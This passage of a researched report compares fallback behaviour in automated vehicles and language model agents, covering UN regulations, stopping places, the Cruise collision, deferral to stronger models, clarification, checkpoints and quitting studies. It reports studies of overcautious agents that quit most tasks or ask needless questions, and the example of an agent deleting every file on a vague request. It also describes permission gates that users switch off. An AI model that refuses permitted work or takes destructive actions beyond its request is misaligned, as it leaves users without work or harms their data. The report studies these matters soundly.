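The large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. No threshold could have produced a correct answer on those 43, and escalating any of them wasted a call to the large model. The test also used a constant threshold and a single run, so the optimal schedule has yet to show an advantage on real models.

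## What an automated vehicle does when it falls back

A vehicle that falls back may first try to hand control to a driver. If nobody takes over, or there is no driver, it manoeuvres to a stop and eventually has to leave that spot. Regulators have written detailed rules for the early part of this sequence but very few for the end.

### From the trigger to the stop

The most specific rules are in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle standards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original text limited it to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

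The trigger determines when the system must issue a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough that the vehicle could still stop in time if the driver never responded. For a failure or an unplanned event, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver, but it sets no threshold for perceptual uncertainty.

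The original text then sets this sequence:

| Time | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Start of the demand | Warns the driver and keeps driving, more slowly if necessary |
| After 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning |
| After 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights, if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Slows down in its lane, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² |
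| At standstill | Switches itself off, leaving the hazard lights on |

After a severe failure, the system may start the fallback manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which is meant for an imminent collision.

At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds after the takeover demand and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops about 200 metres past the point where the demand was issued. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres, much further than a camera can reliably identify an obstacle. During those ten seconds, the system has to keep driving with the same perception whose uncertainty triggered the demand.

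A transition demand therefore suits a problem that is still some way off, such as rain that is getting heavier. A car at 60 km/h reaches an ambiguous shape 40 metres ahead in 2.4 seconds, which is too soon for a handover. The system has to respond itself, even if an attentive driver is behind the wheel. After taking over, a driver may need still more time to drive well.

### The UN rules of 2026

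In June 2026, the same forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but they take effect in different ways.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and take effect six months later. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from June.

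Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a different agreement, whose members include the United States, and takes effect through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own rules. A member that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

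Both texts distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, a system with a feature that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the system must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, the new name for the MRC.

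Regulation No. 157 prescribes the manoeuvre, whereas the new rules mostly require the manufacturer to show that its own design is safe. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring of vehicles in service. The rules therefore specify when a vehicle has to reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples given range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

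SAE, the engineering society that publishes the levels of automation, wanted firmer guidance. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after they leave their ODD. Because this only requires vehicles to aim for such a location, a manufacturer can comply even if its vehicles often fail to reach one.

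The rules for sudden uncertainty are also unsettled. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council have proposed an amendment for features with a fallback user (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It would require the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) on its own whenever too little time remains for a safe handover. The proposers argue that the user would otherwise get control unprepared.

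China is more prescriptive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard, published in July 2026, requires a Level 3 vehicle to be able to change lanes during the minimal-risk manoeuvre if the user does not take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Where to stop

The places where a vehicle can come to rest differ in how safe they are, and also in what the vehicle has to perceive to get there:

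| Resting place | What the vehicle has to perceive | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | The lane, and obstacles within braking distance | Traffic from behind |
| The shoulder | Also gaps in the lanes it crosses, traffic from behind, and whether the shoulder is wide enough and free | Passing traffic |
| A chosen place, such as a car park | Everything that normal driving requires, possibly for several minutes | Little once the vehicle has parked |

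A vehicle has to rely more on its sensors to reach a safer stopping place, but those sensors may be the reason it is stopping. Suppose a car has slowed to 50 km/h and needs five seconds to cross a lane where traffic moves at 100 km/h. An approaching vehicle gains 70 metres on the car in that time, so the car must be able to see reliably well over 70 metres behind it. A map can give the position of the shoulder, but the car needs its sensors to detect a broken-down lorry there.

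An automated vehicle still needs its uncertainty estimate after the gate has triggered, because the estimate helps it choose between stopping in its lane and driving somewhere safer. A gate that outputs only "fall back" discards that information. As a rough illustration, suppose that waiting for help in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, and that there is a car park 2 km ahead. If the degraded sensors make the chance of a serious crash 1 in 10,000 per kilometre, driving to the car park is five times safer than stopping in the lane. If they make it 1 in 1,000 per kilometre, driving there is twice as dangerous as stopping.

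The right fallback also depends on which sensor is in doubt. A car with a dirty front camera but a working radar and clear rear cameras may be able to reach the shoulder at low speed. A car that has lost its rear view should probably stay in its lane. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of MRCs so that the vehicle has a suitable option for each kind of degradation. A vehicle that can narrow its ODD while driving, as Colwell and colleagues proposed, may avoid some stops.

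According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether an MRC is acceptable by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. These factors compound. A fleet that stops in live lanes 100 times a month for 20 minutes each time spends 2,000 minutes a month there. Halving the needless stops and clearing every remaining stop in five minutes would cut this to between 250 and 500 minutes, depending on how many stops were needless. False alarms in the uncertainty estimate therefore affect other road users even when every stop goes as designed.

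### A backup channel

Because the main computer may be the part that has failed, a driverless vehicle needs a second *channel* that can stop it unaided. This channel has its own power supply, computer and connections to the brakes and steering. Waymo's safety report, for example, describes a secondary computer that runs in the background and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the primary system fails.

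In a common design, the main channel plans two paths several times a second, one for continuing the trip and one for stopping. It sends the stopping path to the backup channel, along with a regular signal that it is still working. If several signals in a row fail to arrive, the backup channel takes control of the brakes and steering and follows the last path it received.

From 100 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres. A backup channel with no sensors would drive that distance unable to detect new obstacles, on a path that was clear in the main channel's last sensor data. A backup channel with its own radar can brake harder if a vehicle cuts in. It does not need to recognise traffic signs or predict what a cyclist will do, so its software can be much simpler, and engineers can check it more thoroughly. Similarly, Aslam and colleagues' vehicle was meant to switch to lidar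 software that used no machine learning.

Duplicating a component protects against a random fault but not against a cause that disables both copies. Kröger and Brettin give an example from nuclear power, where operators learned that they needed emergency generators of different designs, not just more of the same kind. Two cameras of the same model will both lose contrast in the same fog. Radar is less affected, so it makes a better backup than a third camera.

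A backup channel can easily detect when the main channel stops sending its signal. If the main channel misperceives the scene, however, its signal still arrives on time, and the stopping path it supplies contains the same mistake. The backup can catch this error only if it perceives the road independently and has a rule for resolving disagreements. Most backup designs therefore protect much better against hardware failure than against perception errors.

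### Whether a stop is safe enough

Stopping is a sensible default. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 60 to 30 km/h removes three-quarters of it, and a stationary car cannot run anyone over. Stopping also requires less knowledge than the alternatives. If a car cannot identify what is ahead, there is little reason to rely on the path it plans around it. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) criticise the industry's reliance on stopping but agree that a vehicle with a mechanical failure or weather-degraded sensors does best to stop as soon as possible.

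They object that this reasoning assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In March 2026, after a shooting in Austin, Texas, that left three people dead and 14 in hospital, an automated vehicle stopped in the roadway and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. It hit nobody, but first responders had to manually steer it out of the way. Tandon and colleagues attribute the incident to perception and planning, but they rely on public reports, which are weak evidence of what the software got wrong.

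Six of the eleven entries in the catalogue describe automated vehicles that stopped in the way of traffic or emergency services. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated stops in travel lanes that held up buses, light rail and streetcars. The other five entries, which include a delivery robot in front of a fire engine and a car that drove away from police, provide little evidence about fallback stops. The catalogue also does not give the total number of stops, including those that went unnoticed or prevented a crash, so it cannot show that stopping does more harm than good.

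Analyzing a single vehicle misses the risk that several will stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in travel lanes on the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, several vehicles in Austin pulled over in a storm and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A later blackout in San Francisco caused jams on a larger scale. Weather or a network fault can trigger the gates of a whole fleet within minutes, so a risk assessment that treats each stop as an isolated event will underestimate the danger.

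In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues, as he has for four years, that SAE J3016 needs a minimum standard for what counts as an MRC. J3016 accepts a stop in the vehicle's path of travel, so a robotaxi that halts in the middle of a junction can count as having achieved its MRC. Smith considers a vehicle awaiting remote assistance to be properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC, but arguably Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. The label matters commercially because a company that runs cars with nobody inside depends on the claim that they can perform the fallback themselves.

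A floor could not apply to every stop, because a vehicle that has lost its steering cannot reach the shoulder. It could instead apply to the design, for example by requiring that a vehicle leave the lane if its steering and rear sensors work. Kröger and Brettin suggest another approach, restricting the ODD to places where the vehicle can stop at acceptable risk. A car might then be barred from a long bridge without a shoulder even though it can drive across without difficulty. This allows the decision to be made in advance, without time pressure, but it shrinks the service area.

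The UN papers address only part of the issue. The new regulation contains a requirement about unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal on the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies that a vehicle may join a motorway or wait to turn even if others have to adjust their speed. These examples cover ordinary driving and do not establish when a fallback stop becomes unreasonable. Another proposal would require strategies for detecting and following instructions from police and other road safety agents. Manufacturers could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the vehicle, as responders did in Austin.

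The reporting rules leave a larger gap. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to achieve an MRC that it needed. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this does not cover conflicts while the vehicle is stopped, or a vehicle that achieves an MRC in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance could therefore count as a success under this rule. In July, the drafters removed provisions on the chosen stop location from the guidance and deferred the question of stops that contribute to a later collision. In September, Britain listed the definition of an MRC and the duties that follow it among the open questions. The group responsible for the next phase first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

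### The Cruise collision

An automated vehicle can also do harm by moving out of the way, as a robotaxi operated by Cruise did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise, which published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit and ran over her, then stopped, which put it in a minimal risk condition (MRC) by almost any definition. But its software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the vehicle, and it was programmed to respond to such collisions by pulling over and clearing the lane. The robotaxi drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

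A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as a person. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software misidentified as a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would remain stopped after a similar collision.

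Tandon and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, but they attribute the additional harm to a sudden stop. According to Exponent, the pull-over caused that harm, and staying still would have prevented it. The blocked ambulance supports a rule that every vehicle must clear the lane, but here that rule would have required the manoeuvre that dragged the woman.

A gate on perceptual uncertainty might have caught this failure if the software had tracked its uncertainty about the impact. Suppose staying put blocks traffic for 10 minutes, and moving with a person under the car is 100,000 times as bad as blocking traffic for one minute. By Chow's rule, the car should then stay where it is unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. That much confidence is hardly justified after an impact with an object that the software can no longer detect.

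### Leaving the stop

The rules for leaving the stop are simple at Level 3. Under Regulation No. 157, the system must switch off after a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the vehicle may not move off without manual input. A driver who is able to drive can then drive away, but the system can be used again only after the engine has been restarted.

Under the European Commission's rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition (MRC) only after the system's self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin, who studied privately owned cars, found few other rules on leaving the MRC. Germany and Switzerland also require a remote operator to check the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. If the system cannot move the vehicle itself, Swiss rules require a driver on site. A 2024 ISO standard always requires human interaction before the vehicle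 resumes its trip. None of the rules Kröger and Brettin examined covers a vehicle whose fault persists, or one with a partial failure, such as the loss of its backup power supply.

When a car stops because it could not interpret a scene, it can be hard to confirm that the cause is gone. A technician can see that a burst tyre has been replaced, but a weakness in the detector may remain after the scene has changed, and the next similar scene will then stop the car again. The operator also sees the surroundings mainly through the vehicle's own sensors, so the evidence for restarting comes from the equipment that was in question.

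Pulling out can require more of those sensors than stopping did. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from a motorway shoulder needs 14 seconds to reach 100 km/h and covers 193 metres. A vehicle behind it at a steady 100 km/h covers 386 metres in the same time. If that vehicle starts less than 193 metres behind, it has to slow down or change lanes. The car's sensors may not detect a vehicle that far away in the rain that caused the stop.

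Kröger and Brettin describe three options for the operator: leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or let it *limp* (move slowly to a better place). In a motorway lane there is a strong case for moving it at once, but the connection may drop halfway, a faulty vehicle may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers used to a stationary obstacle may not expect it to move. On the shoulder, staying put usually involves less risk than rejoining fast traffic, even if the vehicle can drive again. In a city, where speeds are lower and stopped cars are common, there is more time to arrange a recovery.

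Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre and, in two sessions with at most eight experts, worked through five of them as trees of yes-or-no questions. In most branches the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving outside the traffic rules or its design limits, which led them to ask whether vehicles need continuous monitoring from outside. Many branches ended with the vehicle returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective system. The trees identify decisions that the rules leave open, but they include no probabilities, so they don't show how often operators will face those decisions. One such decision is what to do when staying and moving both exceed the accepted risk. Kröger and Brettin offer no solution for this case and expect legal difficulties.

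## What a language model agent does when it falls back

To stop an agent, the harness only has to withhold the next tool call, whereas a moving car needs a planned manoeuvre to stop. But the files, databases and messages the agent has already changed stay as the agent left them, and the people who rely on them may not know that the job is unfinished.

Agents have a wider choice of fallbacks than cars. The table lists them from the least to the most disruptive:

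| Fallback | Who resolves the doubt | The half-finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | The agent | Continues after a few extra steps |
| Pass the step to a stronger model | The stronger model | Continues from the same point |
| Ask the user | The user | Waits for an answer |
| Pause | Whoever resumes the task | Stays open, with its changes in place |
| Undo | The agent, on a second attempt | Returns to an earlier state |
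| Quit | Nobody, unless a person steps in | Ends, with its changes in place |

### Searching again or using a stronger model

An agent that finds two customer records under the same name can read both and check which account is closed. If only one is, the agent has resolved its uncertainty without interrupting anyone. But the extra searches use up steps, and reading is not always harmless. Opening an email can mark it as read, and a query to an outside service can reveal a customer's name.

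A stronger model might help when the agent's model cannot interpret additional information. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model writes its reasoning and then proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action instead. The harness carries out that action without a further check, and the small model takes the next step. In Shaikh's method, by contrast, the larger model takes over the whole question.

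To decide where to measure uncertainty, Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from 100 runs as correct or incorrect. The average token entropy of the action text identified incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the reasoning text. They therefore measured entropy only in the action text and set the threshold so that the large model would handle about five steps per task.

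They then tested the agent on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, with Qwen3-80B as the small model. The uncertainty measure in this table is perplexity, which they define as the negative log-likelihood per token:

| Policy | Success with Qwen3-480B as large model | Success with GPT-5.2 as large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Large model at random steps | 76.0% | 77.0% |
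| Large model at uncertain steps | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Large model only | 79.3% | 78.3% |

The combined agent matched the large model while using it for about 15% of the steps. With Qwen3-480B, the tests cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for the large model alone. Much of the improvement came from using the large model at all, since deferring at random steps already added 8 to 9 percentage points. Deferring at uncertain steps instead added another 3 to 4. That difference is small given the statistical noise in each result, but deferral guided by uncertainty beat random deferral in every combination of models and tasks. In MiniGrid, a simple maze with a locked door, deferring to GPT-5.2 raised success from 85.5% to 95%, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

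On ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further down a bad path. The large model then takes over a task that has already gone wrong, with few steps left to repair it.

### Asking the user

A stronger model cannot tell which colour of shirt a user wants if the user hasn't said. A single confidence score does not distinguish this problem from a difficult choice among many similar shirts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents report two numbers at every step: their confidence that the next action is right, and the uncertainty of the request. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if it leaves a likely preference unstated, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification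 if request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks and removed necessary details from half of the requests, such as the colour of a product or the object to move. If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full request and continued. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question):

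F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, which is 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a method that also keeps earlier scores in the agent's memory. On shopping tasks, it was 0.46. Because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The new method scored only slightly higher than this on household tasks and much lower on shopping tasks. It decided correctly whether to ask in 68% of the household tasks but only 49% of the shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

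On incomplete shopping requests, GLM-4.7 responded with a clarifying question 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1 did so only 11% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's recall on household tasks from 48% to 4%, probably because its scores for most incomplete requests were about 0.5.

Estimating the extra number also lowered the success rate across all models and benchmarks, including some benchmarks without altered requests, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the new method. In the runs that only the new method failed, Matsnev often found that the agent deliberated at length about whether the request was complete, then chose an action hastily.

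The simulated user always answered at once, but an employee may not answer until the next morning. By then, a colleague may have merged the two customer records or closed another account, so the agent should reread the records before acting on the answer. It is also better to ask before changing anything, because a task that has not begun can wait safely.

### Pausing halfway

The agent's closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a state that people and other programs can safely work with, even if nobody finishes the task. The agent may not reach that state just by stopping.

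Damage can keep growing after an agent pauses. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new server. It copies the records, switches the website to the new copy, and is about to switch the billing program when a test invoice shows an unexpected amount. The agent pauses to ask an employee. The website now saves changes on the new server while the billing program still uses the old one. If customers change 200 records a day on the website, a pause over a weekend leaves 400 records that differ between the two copies. The billing program may send invoices to old addresses, and if it also records payments on the old server, neither copy is complete.

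A better fallback is to switch the website back to the old server at once, copy any new changes to it, and then ask. Similarly, if a car becomes uncertain in the middle of a junction, it may be safer to clear the junction before stopping.

A better plan would avoid the problem through *reversible staging*, which means preparing a change where nothing depends on it yet. The old server stays in use while the agent builds the copy, keeps it up to date and tests both programs against it. The agent can pause at any point before the final switch, and the company can delete the copy if it is wrong. Only the switch, which moves both programs together, puts the company's data at risk, and the harness can require a person's approval for it.

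Within a single database, engineers can group changes into a *transaction*, which the database applies completely or not at all. If the agent fails partway through, the database discards the partial changes. But an open transaction can lock the records it has changed, making other programs wait. An agent that asks a question mid-transaction can therefore block others' work, much as a robotaxi waiting for remote assistance can block a lane. The harness can limit the wait by cancelling the transaction after a set time.

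### Undoing

A *checkpoint* is a saved state the agent can return to. It must include both the environment and the agent's memory of what it has done. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that returns a model's reasoning to an earlier point where its uncertainty was low. This works for text, but if an agent has made a payment since that point, rewinding only its memory could make it pay twice. If the harness restores only the files, the agent may look for a file that no longer exists.

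An agent cannot undo some actions by returning to a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A backup can restore the file, but an email cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but it is a new transaction that may depend on the recipient's cooperation. The harness can stage such actions to delay the irreversible step, for example by holding an email for ten minutes, moving a file to a recycle bin, or preparing a payment for someone else to release.

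An agent should ask less often when its mistakes are easier to reverse. In the earlier example, a wrong deletion took 100 minutes to repair and a question took 2 minutes, so the agent had to ask whenever its chance of error exceeded 2%. If a recycle bin reduces the repair to 4 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%, and an agent with a 45% chance of error should delete without asking. But this assumes that someone notices the mistake before the bin is emptied. If a quarter of mistakes go unnoticed until then, the average repair takes 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 100 = 28 minutes. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so the same agent should ask.

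Requiring confirmation for every irreversible action may cause few interruptions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The rate for a particular agent could be very different, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers' emails would need confirmation for almost every task. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

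### Quitting

An agent that quits ends the task without an answer or a correction. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether quitting makes agents safer. They ran 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. In each scenario, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important, and the simulator creates conditions in which a careless agent is likely to cause harm.

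Each model received three versions of its instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. No version used a numerical uncertainty estimate, so quitting depended on the model's own judgement. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

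The mere option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 points. The strict instruction raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results for four of the models show how much the effect varied between the first and third versions:

| Model | Tasks quit under strict instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
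| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points, while the six open-weight entries, which quit less often, gained about 0.04. Most models also had little helpfulness to lose, since they scored only around 1 out of 3 without the option to quit. GPT-5 was an exception. Without the option, it was almost as safe as GPT-4o was with it, and much more helpful.

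The study supports a strict instruction about when to quit dangerous and ambiguous tasks. Every scenario contained a hazard, so the results cannot show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Two of the four conditions for quitting concerned missing information, which a user could often have supplied. But quitting ended the task at once, so Bonagiri and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks the agent could have completed by asking the user a question.

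No one had to clean up after the agent, either. If the agent in the database example quit after switching only the website, the two servers would be in conflict and nobody would be responsible for them. Before quitting, an agent should therefore return the system to a consistent state if it can, and report what it has changed and what remains to be done.

### Why an accurate warning may not help

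Most of the milder fallbacks are meant to rescue the task, but several experiments from 2026 show that triggering them whenever a run is likely to fail can make an agent perform worse.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On HotpotQA, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or less. GLM-4.7 did no better with the interventions than without them, and Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse.

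The explanation is that an intervention can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The formula gives a gain of 10.7 − 6.2 = 4.5 percentage points. If the agent failed only 40% of the time, the same values of r and d would give a loss of 29 points. The break-even failure rate is d/(r + d), or 82%. The estimate of d is rough, because only about a tenth of the pilot runs succeeded without intervention. In the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues' main results show a best gain of 2.8 points for this agent. They calculate that even perfect failure prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because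 the agents rarely recover.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, examined the same problem for uncertainty estimates. They restarted each of 1,864 recorded runs from every step except the last, added one of four kinds of help, and let the agent run to the end. The help was a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. The roughly 82,000 resulting endings show how much each kind of help would have achieved at each step.

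On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failing run, the uncertainty at a step was almost unrelated to the benefit of helping the agent at that step. For advice based on past failures, the best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with that benefit. In runs that help could rescue, the first wrong step usually came in the last third of the run, but help worked best in the middle. The agent may already have committed to a bad plan by the time an error is visible.

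P(True), the model's own probability that its output is correct, was the best measure for timing but among the worst at identifying failing runs. The measure with the highest AUROC may therefore be the wrong one for the gate.

Li and colleagues also tested the trigger from ReDAct, a threshold on perplexity. On AppWorld, the trigger changed the results by between −1.2 and +0.5 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where Piatrashyn and colleagues had tested it, using the trigger during the run raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B from 52.5% to 69.4%. But giving help once in every run achieved 69.0%, so choosing which runs and steps got help added almost nothing on ALFWorld.

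Their own method learns directly from the recorded effects of help and caps the share of successful runs it may disturb at between 5% and 30%. It improved the results in all 12 test settings, by 7.8 points on average, which shows that uncertainty measures do contain useful information about when to help. But training it requires many repeated runs for each new agent, task and kind of help. A company can collect these in a simulator but not with real emails and payments.

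A high AUROC can also be misleading when it is calculated over a mix of easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run the failure rate of its task has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score. Such a predictor can help a company decide which tasks to give to a stronger model, but not which runs to interrupt.

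In the larger collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. For runs of the same task by the same agent, early predictions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early to save computation became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, when there was less computation left to save.

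These experiments measure completed tasks or computation, not prevented damage. Stopping a wrong deletion can be worthwhile even if the task still fails, so the results are stronger evidence against fallbacks that try to correct an agent mid-task than against asking for confirmation before an irreversible action.

### What deployed agents do

Developers want their agents to settle minor doubts themselves and to be careful with consequential actions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects in the real world. The Model Spec itself gives the example of an agent that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the agent should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI says its production models do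 not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists asking unnecessary questions on simple agentic tasks as a sign of excessive caution. It also tells Claude to consider how reversible a possible harm is, and never to assume that an unhelpful response is safe. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge how to balance these aims.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also has a gate that does not depend on the model's judgement. By default, the agent can read files in its working directory but needs approval before it changes code or systems, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* adds that the agent needs permission to read files elsewhere and that the user can stop it at any time. Because this gate depends on the type of action, it can catch an error that the model makes with high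 confidence, but users can turn it off. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%.

The same study measured how often Claude Code stops to ask. In about 500,000 interactive sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Overall, new users interrupted about 5% of its turns and more experienced users about 9%. Claude classified the most common reasons for its own stops:

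| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops have little to do with uncertainty. An agent may know exactly what to do but lack the password to do it. Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Complex tasks also tend to take more steps, so an agent has more occasions to ask. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026 and come almost entirely from programming.

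The study counts questions but does not establish which ones were necessary, so it gives neither a false alarm rate nor a rate of missed triggers. Developers could estimate the false alarm rate by recording what the agent would have done without an answer and checking whether the answer changed it. Missed triggers are harder to count because they leave no question in the log, and developers may learn of them only when someone finds the damage.

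## The people who receive handovers and escalations

A gate can trigger at the right moment and still fail if the person who receives the problem responds too late or incorrectly. In well over a hundred experiments, researchers have measured how drivers respond, and a power cut in December 2025 severely tested one company's remote assistants. There is much less evidence about people who supervise language model agents.

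### How quickly drivers take over

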